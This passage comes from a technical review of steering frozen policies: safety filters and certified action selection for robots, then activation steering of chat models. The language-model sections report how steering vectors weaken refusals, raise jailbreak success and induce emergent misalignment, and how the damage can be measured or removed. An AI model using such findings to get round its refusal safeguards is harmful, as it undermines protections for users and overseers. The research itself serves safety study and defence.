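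### When the judge is wrong

Best-of-N only executes actions that the policy can propose, but it can make a rare action common. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is unsafe. Without selection, 9.5% of episodes with 100 decisions contain an unsafe action. If the policy draws eight proposals per decision and the judge always ranks unsafe proposals highest, the figure rises to 55%. A judge that rewarded only speed would have this effect in the introduction's example, where the fastest movement was the unsafe one.

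Drawing more proposals gives the judge more opportunities to make such a mistake. Nakamoto and colleagues measured how this affected a simulated arm's success at putting an aubergine in a basket. They compared two judges trained with different algorithms. One algorithm, Cal-QL, is designed to lower the scores of actions unlike those in the recordings.

| Proposals per step | Judge trained with IQL | Judge trained with Cal-QL |
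|---|---|---|
| Unsteered policy | 49% | 49% |
| 10 | 59% | 77% |
| 30 | 47% | 81% |
| 50 | 42% | 84% |
| 100 | 35% | 63% |

With 100 proposals, using the IQL judge gave considerably worse results than using no judge. The Cal-QL judge continued to work well with more proposals than the IQL judge did, but its performance also dropped at 100. On a second task, picking up a can, neither judge's performance clearly declined.

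Hong, Pesaranghader and Yun (2026), in *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute*, found the same problem with a simulated robot that grasps a moving bottle. A motion planner proposed the grasps, and a randomly chosen one succeeded 47.5% of the time. A neural judge trained on a small set of labelled grasps did best with two candidates. With the full set it fell to 43.7%, below random choice. The researchers split the benefit of choosing into two parts:

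gain over random choice = candidate opportunity − selection loss.

Candidate opportunity is the difference between the best candidate and an average one, and selection loss is the difference between the best candidate and the one the judge picks. Adding candidates increases the opportunity, but it helps only if the loss grows more slowly than the opportunity.

Better training data reduced the loss. Recognising a successful grasp in a recording is much easier than predicting one, so Hong and colleagues first trained a simple classifier to recognise success in short clips. They used its scores on unlabelled recordings to train the judge, which still had to predict success before the robot moved. The neural judge then reached 60.9%, and a judge built from decision trees rose from 59.6% to 69.0%. Choosing grasps by their results in earlier trials gave 85.4%, so even the better judge missed many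 good candidates.

Predicted video is not yet a reliable substitute for real outcomes. In a pushing task, a program picked the best of four actions every time when given simulated futures, but only 27.1% of the time when given a world model's predictions. Guessing would give 25%. Yuan and colleagues used a different world model and task, but the result shows how much their method depends on accurate predictions.

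Small errors matter more over long tasks. *RoboVerify* (2026) finds that extra samples make the right action more likely to be available, but success still falls roughly as qⁿ, where n is the number of decisions and q is the reliability of each one. At 99% reliability, only 37% of episodes with 100 decisions contain no mistake. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that a nearly correct judge can be useless, by constructing one whose values are correct but arrive one step late. This judge gives every candidate the same score, so choosing with it is no better than sampling at random.

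*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that those needing less time and fewer resources generally gave less trustworthy judgments. Explicit rules can give formal guarantees, but only where the rule, the measurements and the assumed physics match reality.

### Barrier certificates and safety filters

A shelf has a position and a size, so an engineer can write down what it means to stay clear of it. The usual tool is a barrier function h, which is positive where the robot is safe, zero on the boundary and negative where it violates the constraint. For the shelf, h can be the distance between the shelf and the robot's hand.

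Requiring h to be positive at the next step is not enough, because a fast-moving hand may already be too close to stop. A control barrier function therefore also limits how quickly the robot can use up its clearance:

h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now),

with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and the hand is 8 cm from the shelf, it may come within 4 cm at the next step, then 2 cm, then 1 cm. It can keep approaching but never arrives.

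A safety filter takes the policy's proposed action and finds the nearest one that meets this condition:

minimise ‖a − a_policy‖² subject to h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now).

If the hand is 6 cm below the shelf and the policy proposes moving it up by 5 cm, the filter allows 3 cm. When the condition is linear in the action, finding the corrected action is a quadratic program, which can be solved very quickly. *Latent Barrier Steering* (2026) describes this kind of filtering as a standard way to keep a system inside a safe set, and notes that newer methods apply the same correction during diffusion sampling.

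The filter needs only one proposal and no judge, but it makes the smallest change it can, without considering the task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that these changes can take the robot into situations its demonstrations barely cover. Braking along the original path avoids this, but a robot that only brakes cannot go round an obstacle. Corrections during denoising, like the guidance that follows a person's sketches, can also trap the robot. In one environment, *BarrierFormer* (2026) found that a planner with such corrections was safer than the paper's own method but almost never reached its goal.

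### Certify, then rank

Moroncelli and Roveda use the barrier to reject proposals instead of changing them. Their method, certified action selection at test time (CAST), makes each decision as follows:

1. The frozen diffusion policy draws several chunks of commands, usually eight.
2. A model predicts where each chunk would take the robot, and the system discards any chunk that fails a safety test.
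3. A critic ranks the remaining chunks, and the robot executes the best one.
4. If no chunk remains, the system falls back on the filter's correction or on a backup such as braking.

The critic is a group of five small networks that predict whether the policy will complete the task. For the can-moving arm, the researchers trained the critic on 2,000 episodes of the frozen policy before choosing any constraint. It can therefore be ready when a new constraint appears.

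A chunk passes the test, and counts as certified, if its predicted clearance at every step j is at least

δ + q + (1 − α)ʲ · h(now).

Here δ allows for errors in the robot's predicted position and q for errors in forecasting a moving hazard. Suppose the hand is 8 cm from an obstacle, α is 0.5, δ is 2 cm and q is 1 cm. The predicted clearance must then be at least 7 cm after one step and 5 cm after two. The full version of the test also checks several steps of braking after the chunk. For a limit on effort, a chunk passes if its effort plus everything spent so far stays within the budget for that number of decisions.

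A certified step is safe whichever certified chunk the critic ranks highest, provided that the prediction errors stay within their margins. The real clearance can be smaller than the predicted clearance by at most δ + q, and the test requires the predicted clearance to exceed δ + q, so the real clearance cannot become negative. The system discards unsafe proposals before the critic ranks anything, so they cannot be chosen even if the critic would score them highly. This guarantee covers only the dangers that the constraint describes. With a barrier around a shelf, for example, the critic can still choose a chunk that knocks over a glass.

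The proviso about prediction errors also matters. The researchers tested wheeled robots whose motors were up to 30% weaker than the model assumed. With the weakest motors and the worst of three policies, CAST violated the constraint in 38% of episodes.

For moving hazards, conformal prediction can set q from recorded examples so that forecast errors stay within the margin for a whole episode with, say, 95% probability. This guarantee holds only if the hazard does not react to the robot, so it no longer applies when a person steps aside to let the robot pass.

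**Closeness.** As the introduction explained, a policy that always satisfies a constraint must lie at least ln(1/β) nats from the original, where β is the share of the original's proposals that satisfy it. Moroncelli and Roveda show that selection stays near this minimum. If the batch contains a certified chunk, the divergence of the executed action from the original policy satisfies

ln(1/β) ≤ KL ≤ ln(1/β) + ln(Nβ/p) ≤ ln(1/β) + ln N,

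where N is the number of proposals and p = 1 − (1 − β)ᴺ is the chance that at least one is certified. Discarding the other proposals multiplies the probability of each certified action by 1/β, and choosing among several can multiply it again by at most Nβ/p.

If one proposal in five is certified and the policy draws eight, the probability p that at least one is certified is 83%, and the divergence lies between 1.61 and 2.26 nats. A filter that projects actions onto the boundary has infinite divergence because it moves them outside the policy's support. But this comparison covers only decisions for which a certified proposal exists. In the other 17%, CAST needs its fallback, and if that is the filter, the divergence is also infinite. In an episode of 75 decisions, CAST would need the fallback about 13 times.

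### Results with five constraints

The introduction reported how the unmodified can-moving controller performed under five new constraints. The table shows how often each method completed the task without ever violating the constraint, in 200 simulated episodes per constraint. "Rank, then filter" uses the same proposals and critic as CAST but reverses the steps, first choosing the proposal the critic scores highest and then correcting it.

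| Constraint | Frozen policy | Filter | Rank, then filter | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle | 34% | 61% | 89% | 89% |
| Fast obstacle | 28% | 49% | 81% | 85% |
| Effort budget | 0% | 37% | 46% | 70% |
| Ceiling and wall | 8% | 47% | 72% | 79% |
| Pillar | 17% | 53% | 86% | 86% |

The filter already prevented nearly all the violations. The robot broke the constraint in at most 2.5% of episodes with the filter and at most 0.5% with CAST. CAST's main advantage was that the robot still delivered the can.

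Most of CAST's advantage over the filter came from having a good critic, which the filter lacked. Even with no added constraint, choosing the best of eight proposals raised success from 56% to 91%. Without the critic, when the robot executed the first certified proposal, success was 39% to 60%, close to the filter's.

The fairer test of certifying first is the comparison with "rank, then filter". The order made no difference for the moving obstacle and the pillar, because the filter only had to make a small detour. It mattered most for the effort budget, where the filter scaled down the whole movement. Under a tighter budget, CAST succeeded 53% of the time and "rank, then filter" only 16%. Scaling the policy's own proposal without any ranking succeeded 26% of the time, so using the critic to choose a movement and then scaling it down was worse than not using the critic at all. On another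 task, fitting a nut over a peg, the budgets required smaller changes, and ranking first did slightly better than CAST.

With an obstacle in the way, CAST needed only two proposals to reach 87% success. Eight did no better, and 32 lowered success to 77%. Moroncelli and Roveda prove that the possible gain from ranking grows no faster than the square root of the number of proposals. Each extra proposal also raises the chance of drawing a chunk that the critic badly overrates. If 1% of certified chunks are badly overrated, a batch of eight contains at least one 8% of the time, and a batch of 32 does 27% of the time. The certificate keeps these chunks from breaking the constraint, but they can still make the robot fail its task.

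### Dead ends

A robot can have safe actions now but none later. Moroncelli and Roveda studied this with a wheeled robot whose policy had learned to pass an obstacle on either side. They then closed one side with a forbidden zone. At the start, chunks that head for the closed side are safe. Once the robot has committed to that side, only chunks that brake pass the test, and the policy has never learned to turn back.

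In 20% of all episodes with the filter and 15% with CAST, the robot got stuck on the way. CAST's joint success rate was 81%, slightly below the 86% of "rank, then filter", whose corrections could slide the robot along the edge of the zone.

CAST did much worse with more proposals, succeeding only 14% of the time with 1,024 per decision. The critic had learned which movements complete the task when nothing is in the way, so it could still rate the closed route highly. Suppose the policy picks each side half the time and the critic rates the closed one slightly higher. A robot that takes the first proposal gets through about half the time, but one that takes the highest-rated of eight chooses the open side only if all eight go there, which has a probability of 0.4%.

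The remedy is to check whether the policy will be able to continue after a chunk. A chunk's viability is the probability that, after executing it, the policy keeps finding certified proposals for a given number of decisions or reaches the goal before then. To estimate viability, the system simulates four continuations of each candidate chunk, drawing four new proposals at every decision. It then executes the highest-ranked chunk for which at least half of the continuations succeed.

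With a lookahead of eight decisions, or 3.2 seconds, joint success rose from 81% to 99%. Choosing by viability without the critic did just as well. Lookaheads of one, two or four decisions gave only 80% to 83%, because they ended before the robot ran into trouble.

A dead end can be more dangerous than a robot stopping in front of an obstacle. In a test with a simulated quadrotor, the filter always kept the vehicle out of a no-fly zone, but its changes to the thrust caused a crash in 56% of episodes. Counting only no-fly zone violations would have missed these crashes. Joint success was 44% with the filter, 68% with CAST and 93% with the viability check.

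The simulations need a good model of the robot and made each decision about 10 to 50 times slower. A network trained on 3,000 logged episodes can estimate viability instead, and it reached 95% with the wheeled robot and 98% with the quadrotor. Training the critic on examples with forbidden zones also worked, with 98% and 100%, but someone has to anticipate that kind of constraint. The viability check lowered success from 88% to 77% when the can-moving arm had to avoid a pillar in two new positions, because CAST's choices were already viable and the extra caution slowed the arm's progress.

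Viability depends on both what the robot can physically do and what its policy is likely to propose. Suppose that, in every state the robot reaches, at least half of the policy's proposals are safe and lead to another such state. If the robot always executes one of these when it can, the chance that it will have none to choose from at some point within 50 decisions is at most 20% with eight proposals per decision and 0.08% with 16. If the policy never proposes such an action, drawing more proposals cannot help.

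### When no proposal is safe

The filter can still act in that situation, because it can construct an action the policy would never propose. CAST therefore depends on the filter, or on a backup manoeuvre, whenever a batch contains no certified chunk. Almost no proposal fitted the quadrotor's tightest energy budget, and under that budget the filter succeeded in 17% of episodes while CAST succeeded in none. The filter also works with a deterministic policy, which gives CAST no alternatives to choose from.

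But the remaining violations involved the fallback. A filter's correction does not always pass the safety test, because its calculation is approximate and the constraint may be impossible to meet in time. In the nut-and-peg task, every episode in which CAST broke the constraint included a fallback action that failed the test. The 554 episodes with only certified chunks had no violations. With a large obstacle, 12 cm in radius, batches often contained no safe proposal, and CAST and the filter each violated the constraint in about 30% of episodes.

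One alternative is to finish the braking manoeuvre that the system checked together with the last certified chunk. Moroncelli and Roveda compared the two fallbacks in episodes where a pedestrian crossed the wheeled robot's path. With forecast margins calibrated over whole episodes, replacing the filter's corrections with the braking manoeuvre raised CAST's joint success from 60% to 81%. The share of episodes in which robot and pedestrian touched also rose, from 0.7% to 1.3%.

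Across all the controllers tested with the braking fallback and these margins, 50 such contacts occurred in 7,500 episodes, all after the robot had stopped. The simulated pedestrian ignored the robot and walked into it. The certificate covers the robot's own movement until it stops, so it does not protect against a person or vehicle that then runs into it.

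## Steering a language model through its internal activations

A chat model's safety rests largely on the refusals it learned in training, because a filter can't measure a sentence's safety the way it can compare a robot's next position with the position of a shelf. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals. Activation steering changes no weights, so it directly tests whether freezing the weights also preserves the refusals.

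### How to make and apply a steering vector

While a language model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, known as the activation. Each layer adjusts this list and passes it on, and the final list determines the probabilities of the next token. To make a steering vector, a developer collects pairs of texts that differ mainly in one property, runs them through the model and averages the difference between their activations:

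v = (1/N) · Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ)].

Here h(xᵢ) is the activation for text i at a chosen layer, h(xᵢ⁺) is the activation for the version with the desired property, and N is the number of pairs. While the model runs, the developer adds the vector at that layer,

h → h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the property. Nothing in the method limits how far the next-token probabilities can move.

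Xiong and colleagues made one vector from 400 examples of requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a format that programs can read. They set α separately at each token, adding just enough of v to bring the activation's component along v to its average for requests that asked for JSON.

Subtraction cancels what the two versions of a text share, but the vector contains everything that differs between them on average, including differences the developer didn't intend. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one for how strongly the model leans towards JSON and one for how cautiously it responds. If requests with the JSON instruction average (3, 1) and the same requests without it average (1, 2), the vector is (2, −1). Adding it makes the model more likely to write JSON but also less cautious, even when the request is harmful.

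### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Xiong and colleagues tested the JSON vector on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. They made a second vector to reduce unnecessary refusals. To build it, they paired 100 everyday Alpaca instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, then used principal component analysis to find the direction that best separated the two.

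Both vectors had their intended effects. The compliance vector cut Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON outputs by 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model.

The researchers then gave the models 400 undisguised harmful requests. Compliance steering raised Llama-3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector, whose purpose is unrelated to safety, raised Llama-2's from 0% to 11.5%. Qi and colleagues measured 16.1% after fine-tuning the same Llama-2 model on Alpaca, but they used different requests and a different judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Freezing the weights clearly did not prevent a substantial loss of safety.

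Steering also made the models easier to attack. In these tests, the attacker could not see or change the vector, and a program repeatedly rewrote each harmful request based on the model's answers. One attack succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama-2, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with compliance steering. On the same model, compliance steering raised the success rates of two other attacks from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%. The JSON vector raised them to 14% and 26%, but with only 50 requests per test, that is two and three extra successes, which could be due to chance.

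Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage partly to changes in the first few words of a reply, where a refusal normally begins. As with fine-tuning, the probabilities changed most there. They also found that steering moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map of one late layer, 60.8% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side with compliance steering and 58.2% with the JSON vector. This shift cannot fully explain the damage, because compliance steering did more damage than the JSON vector although almost the same share of requests crossed. Such maps also distort distances.

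### Why ordinary tests miss the damage

A developer who steers a model would normally check that it still works and still refuses harmful requests. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) shows that a model can pass both checks and still be less safe than before. Goyal and Daumé steered models to reduce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

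One study compared five ways of finding a steering direction on four models. The training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the vectors would leave those refusals intact. Besides the ordinary checks, the study used 2,500 adversarial prompts, made by placing each of 25 known jailbreak texts before each of 100 harmful requests. The table shows the results before and after steering with a mean-difference vector.

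| Model | Answers suspicious-looking harmless requests | MMLU score | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

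None of the changes in MMLU was statistically significant, and safety on ordinary harmful requests fell clearly only for the 3B Llama. A developer who looked only at the first three columns of results would probably have approved most of these models. But resistance to adversarial prompts fell in all four models, and the other methods had the same weakness. One of them finds a direction for genuine refusals and removes it from the steering vector. With the 8B Llama, this method reduced safety by 3 percentage points on ordinary harmful requests and by 25 on adversarial ones.

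To see why, suppose the model in the two-number example refuses any request with a wariness score above 3. A plainly harmful request scores 6. A harmless request that looks suspicious scores 3.5, and so does a harmful request disguised to look harmless. Steering that lowers every score by 1 stops the model from refusing the harmless request, but it also makes the model answer the disguised one, since both now score 2.5. An ordinary safety test would miss this because the plainly harmful request still scores 5 and is refused.

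Goyal and Daumé found this kind of overlap in Qwen's activations. Harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak text lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer these. Their procedure for choosing the vector's strength couldn't detect the problem because it used no adversarial prompts. It picked the strength with the largest gap between how often the model answered suspicious-looking harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones. Adding known jailbreaks at this stage might help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the result may not carry over to new attacks.

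The weakness also affects steering unrelated to refusals. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models followed the text more often and still answered correctly without one, but they became easier to mislead with irrelevant information.

Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch. Developers should test the steered model, including with automated attacks, and repeat the tests whenever they change the vector, its layer or its strength.

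### Overlap with the refusal direction

Some steering vectors damage a model's safety far more than others, and the trait a vector targets is a poor predictor of the damage. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, the model and the attack, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50.

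To explain these differences, the researchers compared each steering vector with the "refusal direction" that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. This direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, and adding it makes a model refuse. Li and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In five of the six models, similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on one type of attack. For each 0.1 decrease in similarity, attack success rose by about 19 more percentage points per unit of steering strength in Qwen2.5-32B, and by about 4 more in Llama-2-7B. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no clear relationship.

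Steering with a vector that points along the refusal direction made the Qwen models harder to jailbreak, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests.

An obvious remedy is to subtract the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction. In the five larger models, this reduced the effect on attack success by only about 15% to 25%. So although similarity identifies dangerous vectors well, the overlap itself seems to cause only part of the damage. Li and colleagues suggest this is because refusals may also depend on other directions, and later layers may recreate the removed component.

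### Finding and removing the harmful component

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, search for the direction to remove instead of taking it from an earlier study. Their method is called CAST, but is unrelated to Moroncelli and Roveda's method of the same name. It learns a direction r of length 1 and subtracts the part of the steering vector that lies along it:

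v* = v − (r·v) r.

They then scale v* back to the original length of v. The search for r has one aim and two limits:

- On harmful requests, the steered model should be at least as likely as the unsteered one to begin with a refusal.
- On prompts about the trait being steered, the word probabilities under v* must stay within a tolerance ε of those under v, as measured by KL divergence.
- On harmless requests that look dangerous, steering must not make a refusal more likely.

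To measure refusals, they take a short list of words that often occur in them, such as "cannot" and "sorry", and calculate

D = Σ p(s) · ln( p(s) / q(s) ),

where p gives the unsteered model's probability for each word s on the list and q the steered model's. If the list contained a single word whose probability fell from 90% to 60%, D would be 0.36. If it rose to 95%, D would be −0.05. The full KL divergence can never be negative, but D can, so minimising it may make the model refuse harmful requests more often than it originally did. The calculation covers only the first four tokens of a reply.

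The algorithm combines the aim and the limits in one quantity to minimise:

(loss of refusals) + λ₁ · (change in steering effect − ε) + λ₂ · (added false refusals).

The weights λ adjust automatically to enforce the limits, as the penalty weight does in LP-DS, the method for steering a robot's noise. For the two smaller models, the search took about 90 minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for three traits: corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They learned r from plain harmful requests and three simple attacks, then added three automated attacks for the test. The table gives the average attack success rate at a strength of 1, with the rate for the worst combination of trait and attack in brackets.

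| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the learned direction from the steering vector brought the Llama model close to its original safety and made both Qwen models harder to attack than they had been without steering. Removing a purely harmful component should only undo the damage, so the rest of the vector must have encouraged refusals in the Qwen models.

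The corrected vectors still steered the models. An AI judge scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, and the corrected vectors produced on average 105% of the original change in the smaller Qwen model, 88% in the larger one and 113% in Llama. The clearest loss came when steering the larger Qwen model towards the traits, which kept about 75% of the effect. On a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, the false refusal rate was at most 3.2 percentage points higher than the unsteered model's.

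The tolerance ε limits how much the search can reduce the steering effect to improve safety. For power-seeking in the larger Qwen model, the original vector raised the trait score by 1.64 points on a ten-point scale and attack success by 9.9 percentage points. With ε at 0.001, the trait score still rose by 1.52, and attack success was 2.7 points below the unsteered model's. With ε at 0.01, attack success was 4.0 points below the unsteered model's, but the trait score rose by only 0.65. Most of the safety gain therefore came with little loss of steering effect. Both limits are necessary because, without them, the search produced a version of Llama that refused about 50 percentage points more harmless requests and showed less of the trait than before steering.

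Some damage remains that does not show in the averages. At a strength of 1.5, the original corrigibility vector raised the success rate of one simple attack on Llama by 47.2 points over the unsteered level, and the corrected vector still raised it by 12.5.

A developer also has to repeat the search for every new vector. When Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for the three traits and removed the result from a sycophancy vector, the vector still raised attack success by 4.7 points, down from 10.6. Removing a direction learned specifically for that vector brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered level. The method also worked for a vector that only makes answers shorter. The original vector raised attack success by 8.0 points, while the corrected one lowered it by 12.3 and shortened answers just as much.

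### Steering to restore safety

Vectors can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried this with models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such a model can describe something dangerous in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer, so they judged both.

One steering method uses 20 safety principles, covering topics such as privacy and physical harm. Each principle has a direction, which runs from the average activation of unsafe examples to the average activation of safe ones. The system adds that direction to a new prompt's activation only if the activation is closer to the unsafe average than to the safe one. It does this once, in the last layer, before the model starts to write.

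The table shows the number of unsafe results on about 2,000 prompts, before and after steering. The prompts came from sources that the researchers had not used to find the directions.

| Model | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

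Steering removed 20% to 48% of the unsafe answers, but the 7B DeepSeek model still answered about 17% of the prompts unsafely. That model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three tests of general ability. MiMo lost more, and the 1.5B model did worse on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

The method helped only within a narrow range of strengths. In separate tests on the two DeepSeek models, the best strength was 2.0, which cut the rate of unsafe results from 60% to 15% for the smaller model and from 80% to 40% for the larger. Weaker steering had little effect, and a strength of 2.5 helped less than 2.0. Adding all 20 directions to every prompt gave a rate of 55% for both models. All these rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that few prompts were tested, so the best strength is uncertain.

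Steering over a longer stretch of text sometimes made the larger model produce incoherent answers that the AI judges still scored as safe. A falling rate of harmful answers therefore does not prove that a model is safer unless someone also checks that its answers make sense.

Stronger attacks require stronger steering, which does more harm to the model's other abilities. *Steer2Edit* (2026) reports that on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, steering vectors that encourage refusals resisted a powerful automated attack only at strengths that sharply reduced performance on ordinary tasks. The paper's own method, which edits the weights instead, made the models much harder to attack while keeping their performance on ordinary tasks stable.

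A developer can also steer a model with text, which requires no access to its activations. Ghosal and colleagues did this by inserting "Wait, think safely" into a model's reasoning. They also tried best-of-N sampling on three models under attack, generating up to 20 possible next steps and picking the safest. Even the safest fell below their safety threshold, but after they inserted the phrase, two samples were enough to reach it. The models could still produce safe reasoning, but without the phrase they did so too rarely under attack for best-of-N sampling to find it. Similar phrases that asked the model to think again without mentioning safety did not work.

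### Steering and fine-tuning on the same models

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, directly compared fine-tuning with steering. They used LoRA to fine-tune six models on insecure code, the kind of data that had produced broad misalignment in earlier work. They ran the same prompts through each model before and after fine-tuning and used the average difference in activations as a steering vector. Adding this vector to the original model's activations should imitate the fine-tuning without changing any weights.

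The table shows how often each version gave a harmful and coherent answer to 313 harmful requests, most of them unrelated to code. The steering strength was 3.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
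| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering did more damage than fine-tuning in all six models, and a second set of harmful requests gave the same result. The steered models' harmful answers also contained less irrelevant code, so they were more usable. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause comparable damage, so the damage came from what the vector contained and not just from disturbing the activations.

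The comparison is not quite even, though, because a strength of 3 adds three times the average shift that fine-tuning caused. When Cao and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-27B at a strength of 1, it gave harmful answers only 0.3% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that steering is more dangerous than fine-tuning when both change the activations by the same amount. It also doesn't show which is safer for a harmless goal such as JSON formatting, because the training data were insecure code.

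In the same series of tests, the rate peaked at 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5. At that strength only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent, so the zero rate does not mean the model had become safe.

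## How far staying close to the original policy protects

Many ways of customising a policy, though not activation steering, limit how far its probabilities can move from the original, usually measured by KL divergence. The hope is that a policy close to an approved one will be about as safe. One test of this multiplies a frozen policy by a second one on simulated robots. Another trains a language model within a fixed limit on KL divergence, where the original policy only imitates people.

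### Multiplying two policies

*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* considers a policy whose owner changes the goal after approving it. A second policy ρ, trained separately for the new goal, gives its own action probabilities, and the customised policy is the weighted product

π_new(a) ∝ π(a)^α · ρ(a)^(1−α).

The number α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the result is the frozen policy π, and as α falls, the goal policy ρ gains influence.

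With a finite number of actions and any α above zero, an action that has zero probability under the original policy also has zero probability under the product, because zero raised to a positive power is still zero. But the experiments used Gaussian policies, which give every action a positive probability density and so don't rule any out.

The introduction mentioned that this product matches a KL penalty when the policies are Gaussian. To see why, suppose a designer instead maximises

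(average of ln ρ(a)) − β · KL(π_new‖π).

This is the objective from the introduction with ln ρ as the add-on reward and β as the price of moving, so its solution is proportional to π · ρ^(1/β). Now set β = α/(1−α). Then 1/β is (1−α)/α, and

π · ρ^((1−α)/α) = (π^α · ρ^(1−α))^(1/α).

The right-hand side is the weighted product raised to a power. Raising a Gaussian to a power scales its spread by a constant factor but doesn't move its centre. The simulated robots always executed the central action, so the two methods gave them the same policy. An α of 0.5 corresponds to a β of 1, and an α of 0.9 to a β of 9. Wang and colleagues would describe the same penalty as a reward of ln π plus a reward for randomness.

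The mean of the product is an average of the two policies' means. The frozen policy's mean is weighted by α and the goal policy's by 1−α, and each is also weighted by that policy's precision, which is one divided by its squared standard deviation. Suppose the frozen policy has a mean motor command of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the goal policy has a mean of 0.6. With α = 0.5 and equal standard deviations, the robot executes 0.4. If the goal policy's standard deviation is 0.3, the command is 0.24. But if it is 0.01, the command is about 0.57 even at α = 0.9. A high α therefore does not keep the action close to the original when the goal policy's standard deviation is very small.

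### Where the product helped and where it failed

The researchers trained policies to imitate recordings of simulated robots that run, hop or walk, then froze the policies. The new goals put different weights on forward speed, saving effort and staying upright. Each method ran for 25 episodes in each of the 12 combinations of four frozen policies and three goals.

In every setting, they compared the frozen policy with the best result from the product, the KL penalty or a simple average of the two policies. A difference counted if it exceeded the margin of error of the frozen policy's score. Combining the policies helped in 4 settings, made no clear difference in 5 and hurt in 3. The gains ranged from 55 to 144 points. The losses, all with the goal that favoured speed, were 291, 878 and 2,030 points.

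Choosing the best method and weight after seeing the results makes the combinations look better than what a user could expect to get. With α fixed at 0.5, the product scored below the frozen policy in 10 of the 12 settings and averaged 1,036, compared with 1,507 for the frozen policy.

The same α also put policies at very different distances from the original. On recorded states, α = 0.5 gave an average divergence of 0.39 nats for the running robot's speed goal and 29.4 nats for one hopping robot's speed goal. This makes α a poor measure of closeness. The hopping robot was one of the three that did worse, but its policy was so far from the original that its failure doesn't show that a policy can stay close and still fall over.

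The product's main advantage appeared when the goal policy was bad. The frozen policy averaged 1,411 points in these tests.

| Goal policy | Used alone | Simple average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 200 | 753 | 1,110 |
| Noise added to its weights | 194 | 362 | 640 |
| Random weights | 86 | 164 | 1,500 |

According to the paper, a degraded goal policy tends to be uncertain, so the product gives it little weight. This fits the result for the random goal policy, which did no damage. (The extra 89 points are probably chance, since a random policy contains no information about the goal.) But the noisy goal policy cut the robot's score by more than half. A trained network with disturbed weights may propose wrong actions with high confidence, and the formula gives them as much weight as right actions proposed with the same confidence.

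Harder tests used frozen policies trained on recordings that included expert performance. The table shows four of these nine settings. The scores use the robots' standard reward rather than the new goal, so some decline under the effort-saving goal could be intended.

| Robot and goal | Frozen | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed | 4,920 | 399 | 72 | 62 | 63 | 78 |
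| Runner, speed | 4,796 | −395 | −397 | −447 | −488 | −534 |
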